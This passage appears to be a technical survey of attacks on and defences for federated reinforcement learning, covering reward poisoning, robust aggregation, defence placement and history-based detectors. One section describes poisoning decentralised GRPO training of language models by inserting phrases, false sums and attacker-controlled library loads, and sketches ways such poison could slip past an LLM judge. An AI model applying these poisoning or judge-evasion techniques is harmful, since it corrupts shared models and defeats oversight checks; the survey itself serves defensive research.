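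For example, if an action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 10, an honest client using a discount factor of 0.9 reports about 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. All honest clients in identical environments estimate the same number, and unlike a policy gradient, it doesn't shrink towards zero as training succeeds. Averaging many records before sending them brings the honest clients' numbers closer together, which leaves an attacker less room to distort the result.

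If each of *n* clients collects *T* steps and a share $\alpha$ of them is malicious, the largest error in the final table is, apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the rewards and the discount, on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min} nT}} + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min} T}}.$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is how often a client visits the least visited combination of state and action. The first part is sampling error, and the second is the damage from malicious clients. The damage exceeds the sampling error when $\alpha$ is above about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is ten malicious clients when there are 100 in total. Ganesh and colleagues' formula has the same threshold, although the two methods combine different things.

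Maity and Mitra also proved that no method can avoid an error of order $\alpha/\sqrt{T}$. In their proof, they construct two versions of a problem with one state, one action and random rewards. The average rewards differ slightly, but malicious clients can make the data look the same in both versions. With less data or more malicious clients, the averages can be further apart and the data can still look the same. Unlike the error from heterogeneity, this error disappears as clients collect more experience.

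With a million steps per client, 100 table entries and a 10 per cent risk of failure, the theorem requires at least 47 clients, so it wouldn't cover a federation of ten hospitals. It is also limited to tables, while most systems in this field use neural networks.

A second version of the method handles clients that each see only some of the states. The server combines each entry using only the clients that can observe it, and fewer than half of those must be malicious. A federation with three malicious clients out of ten fails this condition if only four clients see some rare state and two of them are malicious. The server must also know which states each client can observe, and a malicious client could lie about this.

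### Weighting clients by the results they report

*Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (Peivand and Nosratabadi, 2026) combines a robust rule with information about how well each client performs. The clients are four microgrids, local electricity networks that can disconnect from their neighbours. Each learns to protect itself against false sensor readings, for example by changing how power flows through its lines. The microgrids share the first part of their policy networks and keep private the part that chooses actions.

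The server first takes a trimmed mean of each parameter's changes, which with four clients is the average of the middle two values. It also gives each client the weight

$$w_i = \frac{R_i\,q_i}{\sum_j R_j\,q_j},$$

where $R_i$ is the client's average reward and $q_i$ measures how well it detects false readings without raising false alarms. The published formula seems to apply these weights to a single trimmed mean. Since they add up to 1, they would then have no effect, so the software presumably applies them to the clients' separate updates.

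The clients report $R_i$ and $q_i$ themselves, so an attacker can inflate them. If three honest microgrids each report a reward of 1,000 and a quality of 0.6, and an attacker reports 10,000 and 1, the attacker gets 85 per cent of the weight. An honest microgrid with a difficult network would also lose influence, because its rewards are lower. This happened to the robots among dense obstacles when Tun and colleagues weighted clients by return.

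Peivand and Nosratabadi say that training converges if fewer than a quarter of the clients are malicious, which with four clients means none. They also report that their rule reduced the error in the combined update by 98.62 per cent compared with plain averaging. But the poisoned updates differed from the honest update by 22 to 131 times the honest update's length, so a simple limit on length would have caught them all. In a separate comparison, Krum produced the highest reward on both the small and the large test network, though plain averaging also did well. Weighting by results reduced false alarms about sensor readings in some microgrids, but that is a different benefit from resisting malicious clients.

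### Protecting chosen clients in advance

All these methods work better when fewer clients are malicious. An operator can try to reduce the number of malicious clients by protecting clients before training, for example with secure hardware or closer monitoring, but may not be able to afford to protect them all. *Client-Level Defense Placement for Adversarially Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ambreth, Kummari and Guizani, 2026) presents FRL-CDPS, a method that treats the choice of which clients to protect as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds.

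Suppose an attacker can compromise one of three clients, and compromising the first, second or third would reduce the shared policy's return by 10, 6 or 5 points. The defender can protect one client, and protection stops 80 per cent of attacks. If the defender protects the first client, an attacker who knows this expects to reduce the return by only 2 points there, so they attack the second client instead and reduce it by 6. If the defender protects either of the other clients, the attacker can compromise the first and reduce the return by 10.

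The attacker may not know which client is protected. If it thinks each is equally likely, it expects to do about 7.3 points of damage by attacking the first client, 4.4 by attacking the second and 3.7 by attacking the third. It therefore attacks the first and does only 2 points of damage on average. FRL-CDPS accounts for this uncertainty by modelling an attacker that scouts the clients imperfectly and updates its beliefs about which are protected.

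Finding the best placement is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. FRL-CDPS checks every placement within the budget in small federations. In larger ones, it compares a limited set of candidates by simulation.

Ambreth and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, HalfCheetah and a simulated walking robot. It consistently did better than choosing clients at random, and better than UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard methods that learn from past results which choices work best. It also worked well with two server-side defences, FLTG and FedGreed, which makes sense because protecting clients leaves the server with fewer bad updates to handle. By Ganesh and colleagues' formula, cutting the malicious clients from three in ten to one in ten would reduce the number of episodes each client needs by about 40 per cent.

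The method depends on the defender's estimate of how much damage each client could do, which may change during training. The game also assumes that an attacker chooses its targets rationally. Hardware faults involve no such choice, so a placement designed to deter an attacker may leave the least reliable machines unprotected.

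## False rewards, altered environments and poisoned examples

Even when secure hardware stops an attacker from rewriting a client's update, the attacker can still feed false readings to the client's sensors. The client then follows the training procedure exactly, correctly computing and sending a gradient based on corrupted experience.

### A correct gradient for the wrong task

In the earlier left-or-right example, going right returns 10, going left returns 2, and the baseline is 6. An honest client with one episode of each sends a gradient of 2. If someone swaps the two rewards in the client's records, the episodes contribute 0.5 × (2 − 6) = −2 and −0.5 × (10 − 6) = −2, so the client sends −2. An honest client would also send −2 if going left returned 10 and going right returned 2 in its building.

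The attacker could also leave the records alone and move the object the robot is meant to fetch from the right-hand room to the left-hand one. The client's logs, including the rewards, would then be accurate. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks on single learners that change how the environment responds to actions. Some of these attacks also change the rewards.

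A swap is easy to notice if all honest clients share an environment and their gradients are not too noisy, but a smaller change is harder to see. Suppose returns vary by chance with a standard deviation of 8, and each client collects 16 episodes. Honest gradients then average 2, with a standard deviation of about 1. If an attacker lowers one client's reward for going right from 10 to 7, that client's gradient averages 1.25, and about 23 per cent of honest clients send a gradient below that.

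With three such clients among ten, the plain average is about 1.8, so the policy still learns to go right. The attack succeeds when two actions are almost equally good. If going right is better by *d*, the average gradient is 0.25 × (*d* − 0.3 × 3), which is negative whenever *d* is below 0.9. Three clients that each subtract 3 from the reward can therefore reverse any such choice, while their gradients stay only three quarters of a standard deviation below the honest average. The policy loses less than 0.9 per episode on each reversed choice, but a long task can contain many of them.

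### Choosing the false rewards

In *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023) treated the choice of false experience as an optimisation problem. Their formulation lets the attacker alter states, actions or rewards, but the attack they built alters only rewards. Ma, Etesami and Rathi (2024) described the same attack more fully in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning*.

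The attacker chooses false rewards $\hat r$ for every local training step of every round, so as to minimise its own loss $L_A$ once training has finished:

$$\min_{\hat r}\; L_A(\theta^{T}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\hat r - r\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ at every step}.$$

Here $\theta^T$ is the final shared policy, *r* is the sequence of true rewards, and $\epsilon$ is the attack budget. To do general damage, the attacker sets $L_A$ to the return of the final policy. To make the policy behave in a particular way, it uses the distance from a policy of its choice. The attacker sees only its own experience and the shared policy, so it can't solve this problem directly. At each step it instead moves the rewards in the direction that most reduces its client's training objective *J*:

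$$\hat r = r - \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla_r J}{\|\nabla_r J\|}.$$

The effect depends on *J*, which Ma and colleagues leave general. If *J* were the average return, the formula would take the same amount off both episodes in the left-or-right example, and the gradient would stay at 2. Policy-gradient software usually differentiates a different quantity, in which each return is multiplied by the log-probability of the actions taken. With that *J*, the false rewards favour the least likely actions, which pulls a trained policy back towards guessing. If the policy now goes right 80 per cent of the time, and the client records one episode of each kind, a budget of 1 adds 0.14 to the return for going right and 0.99 to the return for going left.

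Actor-critic methods need one more device. In these methods each client also trains a critic, the network that predicts returns, and in the federations that Ma and colleagues attacked, the server averages the critics as well as the policies. The attacker needs accurate predictions to choose harmful rewards, but a critic that learns from false rewards predicts badly. Ma and colleagues therefore gave the attacker two critics, one private and one public. At each local step, the compromised client does the following:

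1. It runs the current policy and records the true rewards.
2. It computes *J* from the true rewards and the private critic.
3. It shifts the rewards by the formula above.
4. It trains its policy and its public critic on the false rewards.
5. It trains its private critic on the true rewards.

At the end of the round, the client sends its policy and public critic to the server. It replaces both with the server's new averages at the start of the next round, but the private critic stays on the client and keeps improving. VA2C-P, an earlier attack on single learners, works less well in a federation because the server overwrites the attack's only critic after a few steps.

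### How much damage the attack did

Ma and colleagues attacked federations that trained with ordinary policy gradients or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method. The server took a plain average of what the clients sent. The tasks were CartPole, Inverted Pendulum, LunarLander and three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. In the 2024 experiments, training lasted 200 rounds of five local steps each, and every result is an average of five runs.

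With a budget of 1, a single attacker could spoil a federation of at most three or four clients, depending on the task, so it made up 25 to 33 per cent of the clients. In CartPole with ordinary policy gradients, it succeeded in a federation of four clients but failed in one of five. The same proportion of attackers was enough in CartPole federations of up to 100 clients. Ma and colleagues plotted the losses as curves without giving figures. The curves for poisoned and clean training separated sooner under PPO than under ordinary policy gradients. In the 2023 experiments, the gap between them was very clear in CartPole and less so in Inverted Pendulum.

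The budget limits how much the whole sequence of rewards can change. Spread evenly over an episode of 300 steps, a budget of 1 changes each reward by about 0.06, while CartPole gives a reward of 1 at every step. Ma and colleagues compared their attack with a random one that lowers each reward by a random amount between 0 and 1. Over 300 steps, this amounts to a change of about 10, ten times the limit on their own attack. The random attack still did less damage and barely affected PPO, so the direction of the change evidently matters more than its size.

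With a budget of 100, one attacker could harm a federation of 100 clients. That budget lets the attacker change the reward by almost 6 at every step, in a task where the normal reward is 1. The server has no access to the rewards, but the attacker's gradient would probably be several times longer than an honest one, and a distance filter might well catch it. With a budget of 1, the same filter would probably accept the attacker.

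The 2024 paper also proves that the attack lowers the shared policy's objective if the budget is small enough. The proof assumes plain averaging and one local step per round. It also assumes that a small step towards the false rewards moves the shared policy in a harmful direction, which is most of the conclusion. The largest drop it guarantees is inversely proportional to the square of the number of clients, so it is 100 times smaller for one attacker among 40 clients than for one among four.

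### Testing the policies that clients send

Ma and colleagues also tried a defence that doesn't compare clients' gradients at all. The server runs each submitted policy for ten episodes, measures its average reward $\bar r_i$, and gives client *i* the weight

$$c_i = \frac{\bar r_i}{\sum_j \bar r_j}$$

when it averages the policies and critics. The microgrid clients of Peivand and Nosratabadi could inflate their own scores, but here the server does the measuring, so a client can only raise its score by sending a policy that works in the server's tests.

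Ma and colleagues tested the defence with two clients, one of them poisoned. A method that only compares the two updates could not decide which to trust, so the defence has an advantage because the server runs its own tests. It contained the attack in CartPole, Hopper and Walker2d but failed in HalfCheetah. Ma and colleagues concluded that it fails in complicated environments, which are closer to real applications.

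The formula itself suggests another explanation. It works as intended only if average rewards are positive:

| Honest policy's score | Poisoned policy's score | Honest weight | Poisoned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| −50 | −150 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 100 | −50 | 2 | −1 |

In the second row, the worse policy gets three times the weight of the better one. HalfCheetah rewards running forwards and penalises effort, so clumsy policies often score below zero. The other three tasks mostly reward staying upright, and their scores are usually positive. The defence may therefore have failed in HalfCheetah because of negative scores, unless the software shifted the scores first. A server could fix this by ranking the policies instead.

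The poisoned client keeps a quarter of the weight even in the first row. The test also favours clients whose environments resemble the server's, as FLTrust's trusted gradient does.

Ma and colleagues did not test their attack against the median, Krum or FedPG-BR. They objected to the work of Fan and of Jordan because a server with access to the clients' environments breaches privacy, but their own defence also needs an environment in which to run the policies. FedPG-BR's guarantee holds whatever the bad clients send, so it covers false rewards too, as long as all honest clients share one environment. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) also considers unreliable clients in a common environment. Zheng and Chen cite both papers on reward poisoning as earlier work and test an attack of their own. The results of 2023 and 2024 are best read as evidence that small changes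 in reward can spoil a plain average, since they don't show how the attack fares against a robust rule.

### Who can falsify a reward?

Fang and colleagues left such attacks out of their study because they think it is often impractical for clients to manipulate environments or rewards. This is reasonable where the operator controls how rewards arise. For example, a hospital's reward might depend on whether patients survive, and an outsider would have to falsify medical records to change it.

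This argument is less convincing for devices in private hands. Ma and colleagues give the example of someone buying an internet-connected device that takes part in federated training, then feeding its sensors false signals. The owner of a smart thermostat could put a lamp next to it, and the thermostat would learn that heating makes the room too warm. This takes no programming, and secure hardware wouldn't prevent it, because the device would run the correct software on a real temperature reading. Writing a malicious update and making a client act at random both require control over the software, yet Fang and colleagues do consider the first practical and include the second in their tests.

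But a lamp isn't enough to carry out the attack that Ma and colleagues designed, which computes new false rewards from the current policy at every step. The actor-critic version also trains a second critic. Someone who can run that code on the device can probably send any update they like. The easy version of reward poisoning is therefore cruder than the one in the experiments and may do less damage.

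With a small budget, the attack needed at least a quarter of the clients. A household with one thermostat in a federation of thousands is far below that. Device owners are a more serious threat when there are few clients, or when one company owns many of the devices and would profit from a worse policy.

### Sharing answers instead of gradients

Some systems for training language models never send updates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question. A simple program scores each answer, typically 1 if the final result is right and 0 if it is wrong. Answer *i* then gets the advantage

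$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s},$$

where $\mu$ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The update makes every token of an answer (a word or part of a word) more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In decentralised GRPO, the clients each write some of the answers and send one another the text, which is much smaller than a gradient. Each client then scores all the answers and updates its own copy of the model. As Gensyn's *Hail to the Thief* explains, the usual defences look for statistical outliers among numerical updates, and these clients don't exchange any. Comparing the honest clients' gradients wouldn't help either, because those clients all train on the same poisoned text and their gradients would agree.

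*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025), the paper behind that article, showed how to exploit this. The score depends only on the final result and the format, so an attacker can write a correct answer and insert any text into the reasoning. Suppose an attacker writes 3 of 12 answers and gets them right, while the other nine are wrong. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each poisoned answer gets an advantage of 1.73, and training makes the inserted words more likely along with the useful ones. If six of the nine honest answers are also correct, the advantage falls to 0.58.

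When only the poisoned answers are correct and they make up a fraction *f* of the group, their combined push is *f* times their advantage, which equals $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. This reaches its maximum when half of the answers are poisoned, and is still 80 per cent of that maximum when one fifth are.

In the main experiments, one of four clients was malicious. The clients trained small language models with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics or programming problems for 100 rounds. Blagoev and colleagues repeated each experiment five times.

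| What the attacker put in its answers | Effect on honest clients' answers |
|---|---|
| The phrase "Hail to the Thief" | Almost all contained it within 40 rounds |
| 2 + 2 = 5 or 2 × 2 = 5 | About 90 per cent repeated the error |
| Code that loads a library the attacker might control | More than half loaded it |
| Correct but needlessly long reasoning | Length more than doubled |

The attacker's answers with false sums still ended in the correct result, because the attacker changed only that one equation. The honest models carried the error through to the end and did much worse on questions that required adding or multiplying 2 and 2. The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion parameters, though most took longer to succeed. Hiding the correct results from the clients didn't help, because the attacker could generate several solutions and assume the most common result was right.

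The attack's success depends on how clients divide the work. If all clients answer the same questions, honest answers compete with poisoned ones in every group, and the attack fails when the attacker's share is very small. If each client picks its own questions and writes every answer in the group, the attacker can fill half the group with poisoned answers and the rest with gibberish that scores 0. The false sums then spread almost as well even when the attacker controls a smaller share of the clients.

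### Checking the answers

Blagoev and colleagues decided against discarding answers with unusual scores, because a rare correct answer is an outlier early in training and the model needs it to improve. Gradient filters are risky for unusual clients for much the same reason. A penalty for moving too far from the original model gave little protection and slowed honest learning. The team tested two other defences.

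The first works only if every client has the same model. Honest clients choose each token from the model's 50 most likely, so a receiving client can run the answer through its own copy and check that every token is in that set. Unlike a gradient filter, this test should accept almost every honest answer. It stopped the inserted phrase and the code attack but not the false sums, because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". Gensyn says the test detected roughly 20 per cent of the false sums. If clients also shared their random seeds and their computers gave identical results, anyone could regenerate an answer exactly, but Blagoev and colleagues did not test this.

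The second defence also works when clients have different models. A separate language model, the judge, checks whether each answer is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content. Answers that fail this check score 0. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the inserted phrase and the malicious code did not spread. The false sums spread until about round 50, after which the honest models unlearned them. Gensyn's article, however, reports no successful use of the judge for code.

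Blagoev and colleagues also measured the percentage of answers that different judges accepted:

| Judge | False sums | Inserted phrase | Honest, correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1.5 | 3.8 | 74.8 |
| 14 billion, no written reasoning | 19.4 | 86 | 95 |
| 7 billion | 7.4 | 38 | 83.2 |
| 32 billion | 1.2 | 37 | 96 |

Having the judge reason in writing raised the share of good answers it rejected from 5 to 25 per cent, which they describe as a slight increase. Rejecting a good answer is also worse than leaving an honest client out of an average, because a correct answer with a score of 0 usually gets a negative advantage and the model learns to avoid it. The largest judge accepted nearly all the good answers but missed more than a third of the inserted phrases, perhaps because it mainly assessed the mathematics.

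Using the model being trained as its own judge failed completely. Training rewarded it only for correct answers, not for spotting malicious ones, so it ended up accepting everything.

Neither defence stopped the long-winded answers. The attacker produced them by asking the shared model the same question 80 times and sending the longest answer with the highest score, so every token was plausible and the reasoning was sound. A length limit would cap the damage but also cut off honest answers to hard questions.

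None of the attackers in these tests tried to evade the defences. One that did might add a sentence that gets the judge to accept the answer. It could also get an improbable run of tokens past the first defence, which checks each token separately. A run of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.1 per cent, could pass if each was among the 50 most likely, although an honest client would generate that run about once in 10<sup>60</sup> attempts.

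## Attacks confined to a few decisions, and checks across training rounds

An attacker that writes its own updates can leave most of what its client has learned intact. In October 2026, Zheng and Chen published the Viability-constrained Behavioral Steering Attack (V-BSA), which alters what the policy learns in only a small share of the states it encounters. The compromised clients push the policy towards a chosen action only in states where it does not clearly favour one action, and they keep each update within the client's own normal range. Filters that check one round at a time miss much of this manipulation, so Zheng and Chen also tested two detectors that use evidence from earlier rounds.

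*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) described an earlier attack that disturbs a single agent at only a few steps of an episode, chosen to lower its return as much as possible. V-BSA applies the same idea to federated training, where the interference changes the policy that every client receives.

### Why undecided states matter

A small change in a policy's parameters alters its behaviour much more where the policy gives actions similar probabilities than where it strongly favours one. Suppose there are two actions, and the change raises the policy's score for one of them by 0.5. If the two actions were equally likely, that action's probability rises from 50 to 62 per cent. If the policy already chose it 99 per cent of the time, the probability rises only to 99.4 per cent.

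One altered decision also affects the decisions after it. A landing spacecraft that fires its engine too late is lower and falling faster at the next step, and it may reach states that were rare in the policy's training.

Zheng and Chen measure indecision by entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is zero when the policy is certain and highest when all actions are equally likely. They prove that, with two actions, ranking states by entropy also ranks them by how much a small random change in the parameters would alter the policy. The proof assumes that the scores are equally sensitive to the parameters in every state. With more actions, the two rankings can differ. In their example, a policy with probabilities of 55, 20, 20 and 5 per cent has higher entropy than one with 40, 40, 19 and 1 per cent, but is less easily changed.

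They also disturbed the inputs of LunarLander policies and measured how much the action probabilities changed. The median change was 6.6 times as large in the undecided states as in the others, even without an attack. They define the measure so that it cannot exceed 1 but report medians of 1.62 and 1.74, so the published values must be on some other scale.

A decision with high entropy is easy to change, but changing it may not do harm. The policy's entropy may be high because two actions are about equally good.

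### Why a single-round filter misses the attack

Each bad update has the same length as the honest gradient the client would otherwise have sent, so a limit on length catches none of them. Each parameter also stays within that client's usual range. The client behaves normally in most states, so a large part of its update is honest.

Noise hides the remaining difference between malicious and honest updates. In the earlier example with a noise-to-signal ratio of 9, two honest updates of length *L* have an expected cosine of 0.1 and lie about 1.34*L* apart. An update of the same length at a right angle to an honest one is 1.41*L* away from it, and even a reversed update, with an expected cosine of −0.1, is only 1.48*L* away. A distance threshold loose enough to accept honest clients will probably accept the right-angle and reversed updates too.

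Zheng and Chen don't claim that their updates will pass every filter. The limits come from the client's own history, not from what other clients send.

### Losses on Lunar Lander

Zheng and Chen trained policies for CartPole, LunarLander and Acrobot, in which a two-part arm has to swing its tip above a line. They used 30 clients, ten of them compromised, and ran each setting three times with different environment dynamics. After 261 rounds of training, they measured the average return over ten test episodes. The table gives the average loss of return on LunarLander compared with training without an attack.

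| Aggregation rule | One shared policy | Ensemble of five policies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −57 | 80 |
| Trimmed mean | 193 | 174 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 434 | 176 |
| FedPG-BR | 288 | 219 |

The ensemble is the voting defence of Fang and colleagues. When each group used FedPG-BR's distance filter, the attack lowered the average return by 218.75 points, from about 229 to 10, in a task that counts as solved at 200.

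Each group of six had exactly two compromised clients. Random assignment would divide them this evenly only about 2.5 per cent of the time, but the even split doesn't obviously favour the attacker, since every group has an honest majority. However, no group is free of attackers, so the guarantee for the vote doesn't apply.

Zheng and Chen logged the votes in the worst of the three runs. The two leading actions tied in 7.9 per cent of decisions without the attack and in 38 per cent with it. In one descent, two policies voted for the main engine, two for doing nothing and one for a side engine. The tie went to doing nothing, and the lander later crashed. Zheng and Chen trace the crash to this decision, but it came about 200 steps earlier, and many other votes were also close. Only one of the five policies was undecided in the tied vote. The other four were confident but disagreed, so by the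 end of training the damage was no longer confined to undecided policies.

Plain averaging was harmed least on this task, perhaps because subtle attacks can move a median further than a mean. Suppose the honest values of some parameter are normally distributed, and ten of 30 clients all send a value half a standard deviation above the honest average. The mean moves by a third of that distance, or 0.17 standard deviations. The median moves almost the whole distance, because the ten identical values are near the middle when all 30 are sorted. FedPG-BR has a related weakness. If it accepts all ten bad gradients but rejects five honest ones, the bad share of the average rises from 33 to 40 per cent.

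### How much the choice of states matters

To test whether the choice of states matters, Zheng and Chen varied only the states in which the attackers interfered and constructed the updates the same way each time. These tests used LunarLander and the FedPG-BR ensemble. The table shows how much return was lost.

| States chosen | Share of states | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
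| Undecided | 5.7% | 148.17 | 137.48 | 370.59 | 218.75 | 148.17 |
| At random | 7.2% | 197.86 | 59.25 | 90.64 | 115.92 | 90.64 |
| At random | 15% | −15.89 | 50.01 | 273.79 | 102.64 | 50.01 |
| At random, one run only | 5.7% | 91.99 | – | – | – | – |
| All | 100% | −4.28 | 36.65 | 49.78 | 27.38 | 36.65 |

The two figures with the most similar number of states are 148.17 for undecided states and 91.99 for random ones, both from the first run. The figure of 36.65 for interfering everywhere is a median of three runs, but in the first run, interfering everywhere did no harm.

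Over three runs, attacking undecided states did 1.89 times as much damage on average as attacking a similar number of random ones. But random choice did more damage in the first run, 197.86 against 148.17, and only 91.99 in the other test with the same dynamics. Those two results for random choice differ by 106 points, slightly more than the 103-point gap between the averages for undecided and random states. By a standard paired test on the three runs, a gap at least this large would occur about 40 per cent of the time if the choice of states made no difference. The results therefore suggest that undecided states are better targets, but three runs are too few to establish it.

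The evidence that interfering in every state works badly is stronger, because doing so did less harm than targeting undecided states in all three runs. Zheng and Chen argue that filters catch updates from these broader attacks more easily. The limit on length may also contribute, because a push towards an action that the policy almost never takes uses more of the allowed length than the same push in an undecided state, but changes behaviour much less.

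### Where the attack failed

When the server trained one shared LunarLander policy by plain averaging, the attacked policy scored higher than the clean one in all three runs, by 57 points on average. The cause is unclear. But plain averaging is not a general defence against V-BSA, because the same set-up lost 351 points under attack in Acrobot, where scores range from −500 to 0.

The attack was also unreliable in CartPole. Against an ensemble using the coordinate-wise median, it lowered the score by only 8.8 points out of 500. With the trimmed mean, the losses were 0, 184.3 and 14.9. Zheng and Chen report an average loss of 110.63 for the ensemble with FedPG-BR, but this appears to come from a variant in which all the attackers pushed towards the same action, where the losses were 139.5, 0 and 192.4. In the standard version, attackers in different groups pushed towards different actions,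 and the losses were 164.9, 0 and 0, an average of 55.

Zheng and Chen attribute the weak results in CartPole to cancellation. CartPole has only two actions, so the change that makes one more likely is the opposite of the change that makes the other more likely, and the two changes are equally strong when the policy gives both actions the same probability. This explanation doesn't fully fit the ensemble. Each group trains its own policy, and both bad clients in a group push it towards the same action, so opposite pushes can cancel only in the final vote.

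The approach worked poorly with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine. Policies for these tasks often explore by the same random amount in every state, so their entropy is the same in every state and can't be used to choose among them. In policies that adjust the amount, entropy stayed high almost everywhere during training. A cautious version of the attack did more good than harm in two of three runs. A stronger version lowered the return by about 82 points in two runs but raised it in the third.

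### What earlier rounds can reveal

Persistent attacks like this are a known weakness of rules that treat each round separately. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that such rules can't avoid them. They consider any algorithm whose result would stay the same if someone shuffled the clients' names in every round. This includes the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. For each such algorithm, some strongly convex problem leaves a final excess loss of at least a constant times

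$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $\delta$ is the share of bad clients, $\sigma^2$ the variance of an honest gradient and $\mu$ the minimum curvature of the loss. More rounds don't remove this error. It has the same dependence on curvature as the earlier example of a drifting policy, where three attackers among ten cost 0.045/*k*.

The proof is for supervised learning with many clients. For *t* rounds, it requires at least 4(1 + log *t*) malicious clients, which is about 26 for the 261 rounds in Zheng and Chen's tests. Those tests had only ten attackers, so the proof does not formally cover them, though its reasoning still applies.

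Tracking each client over time makes a steady bias easier to detect because random errors average out. In the drift example, honest gradients had a standard deviation of 1 in each coordinate, and attackers sent values that were 1 too high in one coordinate. If the server averages each client's values over 100 rounds, the honest standard deviation falls to 0.1, and the attackers are ten standard deviations away. Karimireddy and colleagues instead have each client send a running average of its gradients. In their tests on photographs, this generally improved every robust rule they tried.

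In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) keep the sums on the server instead. Their method, SafeguardSGD, adds up each client's gradients over a shorter and a longer window of rounds. It picks a client whose sum is close to those of more than half of the clients, and permanently removes any client whose sum is too far from the chosen client's. The permitted distance grows with the square root of the window's length, as the noise in honest clients' sums does, so a client that keeps pushing in the same direction eventually exceeds it.

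SafeguardSGD provably almost never removes an honest client if its thresholds are suitable and all honest clients have the same true gradient. A robot in an unusual building does not meet the second condition. Its gradient differs from the others in the same direction every round, so the sum of its gradients drifts away from theirs, as an attacker's does. Using more history, like using larger batches, reduces false positives from noise but makes an unusual honest client easier to mistake for an attacker. SafeguardSGD then excludes that client for the rest of training, and Karimireddy and colleagues call such permanent removal a high-risk decision.

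Checks that use a client's history also depend on stable identities. If different clients can be bad in each round, as Fan and colleagues and Jordan and colleagues allow, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, including those that use information from earlier rounds. Attackers who can rejoin under new names can also avoid being linked to their past behavior, so Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering clients before training.

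### Reputation in supervised learning

Many recent systems use a client's history to compute a reputation score. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), a fifth of the clients began reversing their gradients in round 10. The server needed 15 to 20 rounds to identify them, although reversal is one of the cruder attacks. Honest clients' scores stayed above 0.85, while the attackers' fell from 1 to below 0.3 by round 30.

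Some attackers regained part of their reputation when they behaved honestly around rounds 40 to 50. The score is a moving average that keeps 90 per cent of its old value each round, which is meant to prevent quick recovery. If the latest behaviour supplies the other 10 per cent, a client that behaves perfectly could rise from 0.3 to 0.85 in 15 rounds and then attack again.

Reputation scores are worse at separating malicious clients from honest ones when the honest clients differ from each other. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) found that in AutoDFL, an existing system, malicious clients that planted subtle backdoors kept scores as high as about 0.85 when clients' data differed.

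*STAR-FL* (2026) looks for inconsistency instead. It predicts each client's gradient from its earlier ones, clusters the clients by how well the prediction fits, and flags the smaller cluster. The attackers in its test poisoned their data only every third round, so their updates kept changing. Noisy policy gradients from honest clients would also look inconsistent. A V-BSA attacker pushes towards the same action throughout, so its gradients might be more consistent than those of honest clients. FoolsGold's running totals would also reveal this consistency. *STAR-FL* might still flag such attackers if they form the smaller cluster, but it could equally flag a few honest clients with unusually clean or noisy gradients.

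Another approach compares each client's update with past updates from the whole federation. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes FedMAST, which uses a baseline of updates that the server has already accepted, because coordinated attackers or differences between clients can distort the statistics of a single round. FedMAST stops relying on this baseline when the whole group has moved far from it. Policy gradients would need a similar rule because they change greatly during training. But an attack that goes undetected from the first round would become part of the baseline.

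### Two detectors tested against V-BSA

Zheng and Chen tested their own detectors on LunarLander and set the criteria for success in advance. Under attack, the loss in return had to stay below 49.7 (three standard deviations of normal variation) in both the median and the worst run. The detector also had to keep at least 90 per cent of the normal return when nobody attacked.

Neither of the two detectors met the conditions. The first, a direction auditor, looks for clients that keep pushing in one direction by scoring each update against the coordinate-wise median of its round. The second, a temporal accumulator, collects evidence over many rounds for rejecting each client.

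| Detector | Lost return, run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 148.17 | 137.48 | 370.59 | 148.17 |
| Direction auditor | 49.44 | 153.59 | 89.61 | 89.61 |
| Accumulator | Below 0 | 38.20 | 82.26 | 38.20 |

The auditor rejected only 31.5 to 33 per cent of bad updates, even though it gave bad clients an average score of 0.586 and honest ones 0.215. These averages don't show how widely individual scores vary. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.31, a threshold that rejected 5 per cent of honest updates would catch about a third of the bad ones. To catch 90 per cent of the bad updates, the server would have to reject more than half of the honest ones.

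Rejecting a third of the bad updates doesn't reduce the damage by much. If the server receives 10 bad updates and 20 honest ones, nearly seven bad ones remain, and their share of the average falls only from 33 to about 25 per cent even if the server keeps every honest update. The remaining attackers still push in the same direction every round.

Accumulating evidence works much better because small differences in rejection rates add up over many rounds. Suppose a test flags bad clients in 33 per cent of rounds and honest ones in 10 per cent. After 30 rounds, a typical bad client has ten flags and a typical honest one has three. The accumulator's evidence was on average 5.5 times as strong for bad clients as for honest ones. The server detected 97.5 to 98.5 per cent of the bad clients using what Zheng and Chen call "union rejection".

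They don't define this term. The percentages must be shares of the 2,610 updates that the ten bad clients send in 261 rounds, because shares of the clients themselves could only be multiples of 10 per cent. "Union" probably means that an update counts as rejected if any of several tests rejects it. Combining tests this way catches more bad updates, but an honest update then has to pass every test.

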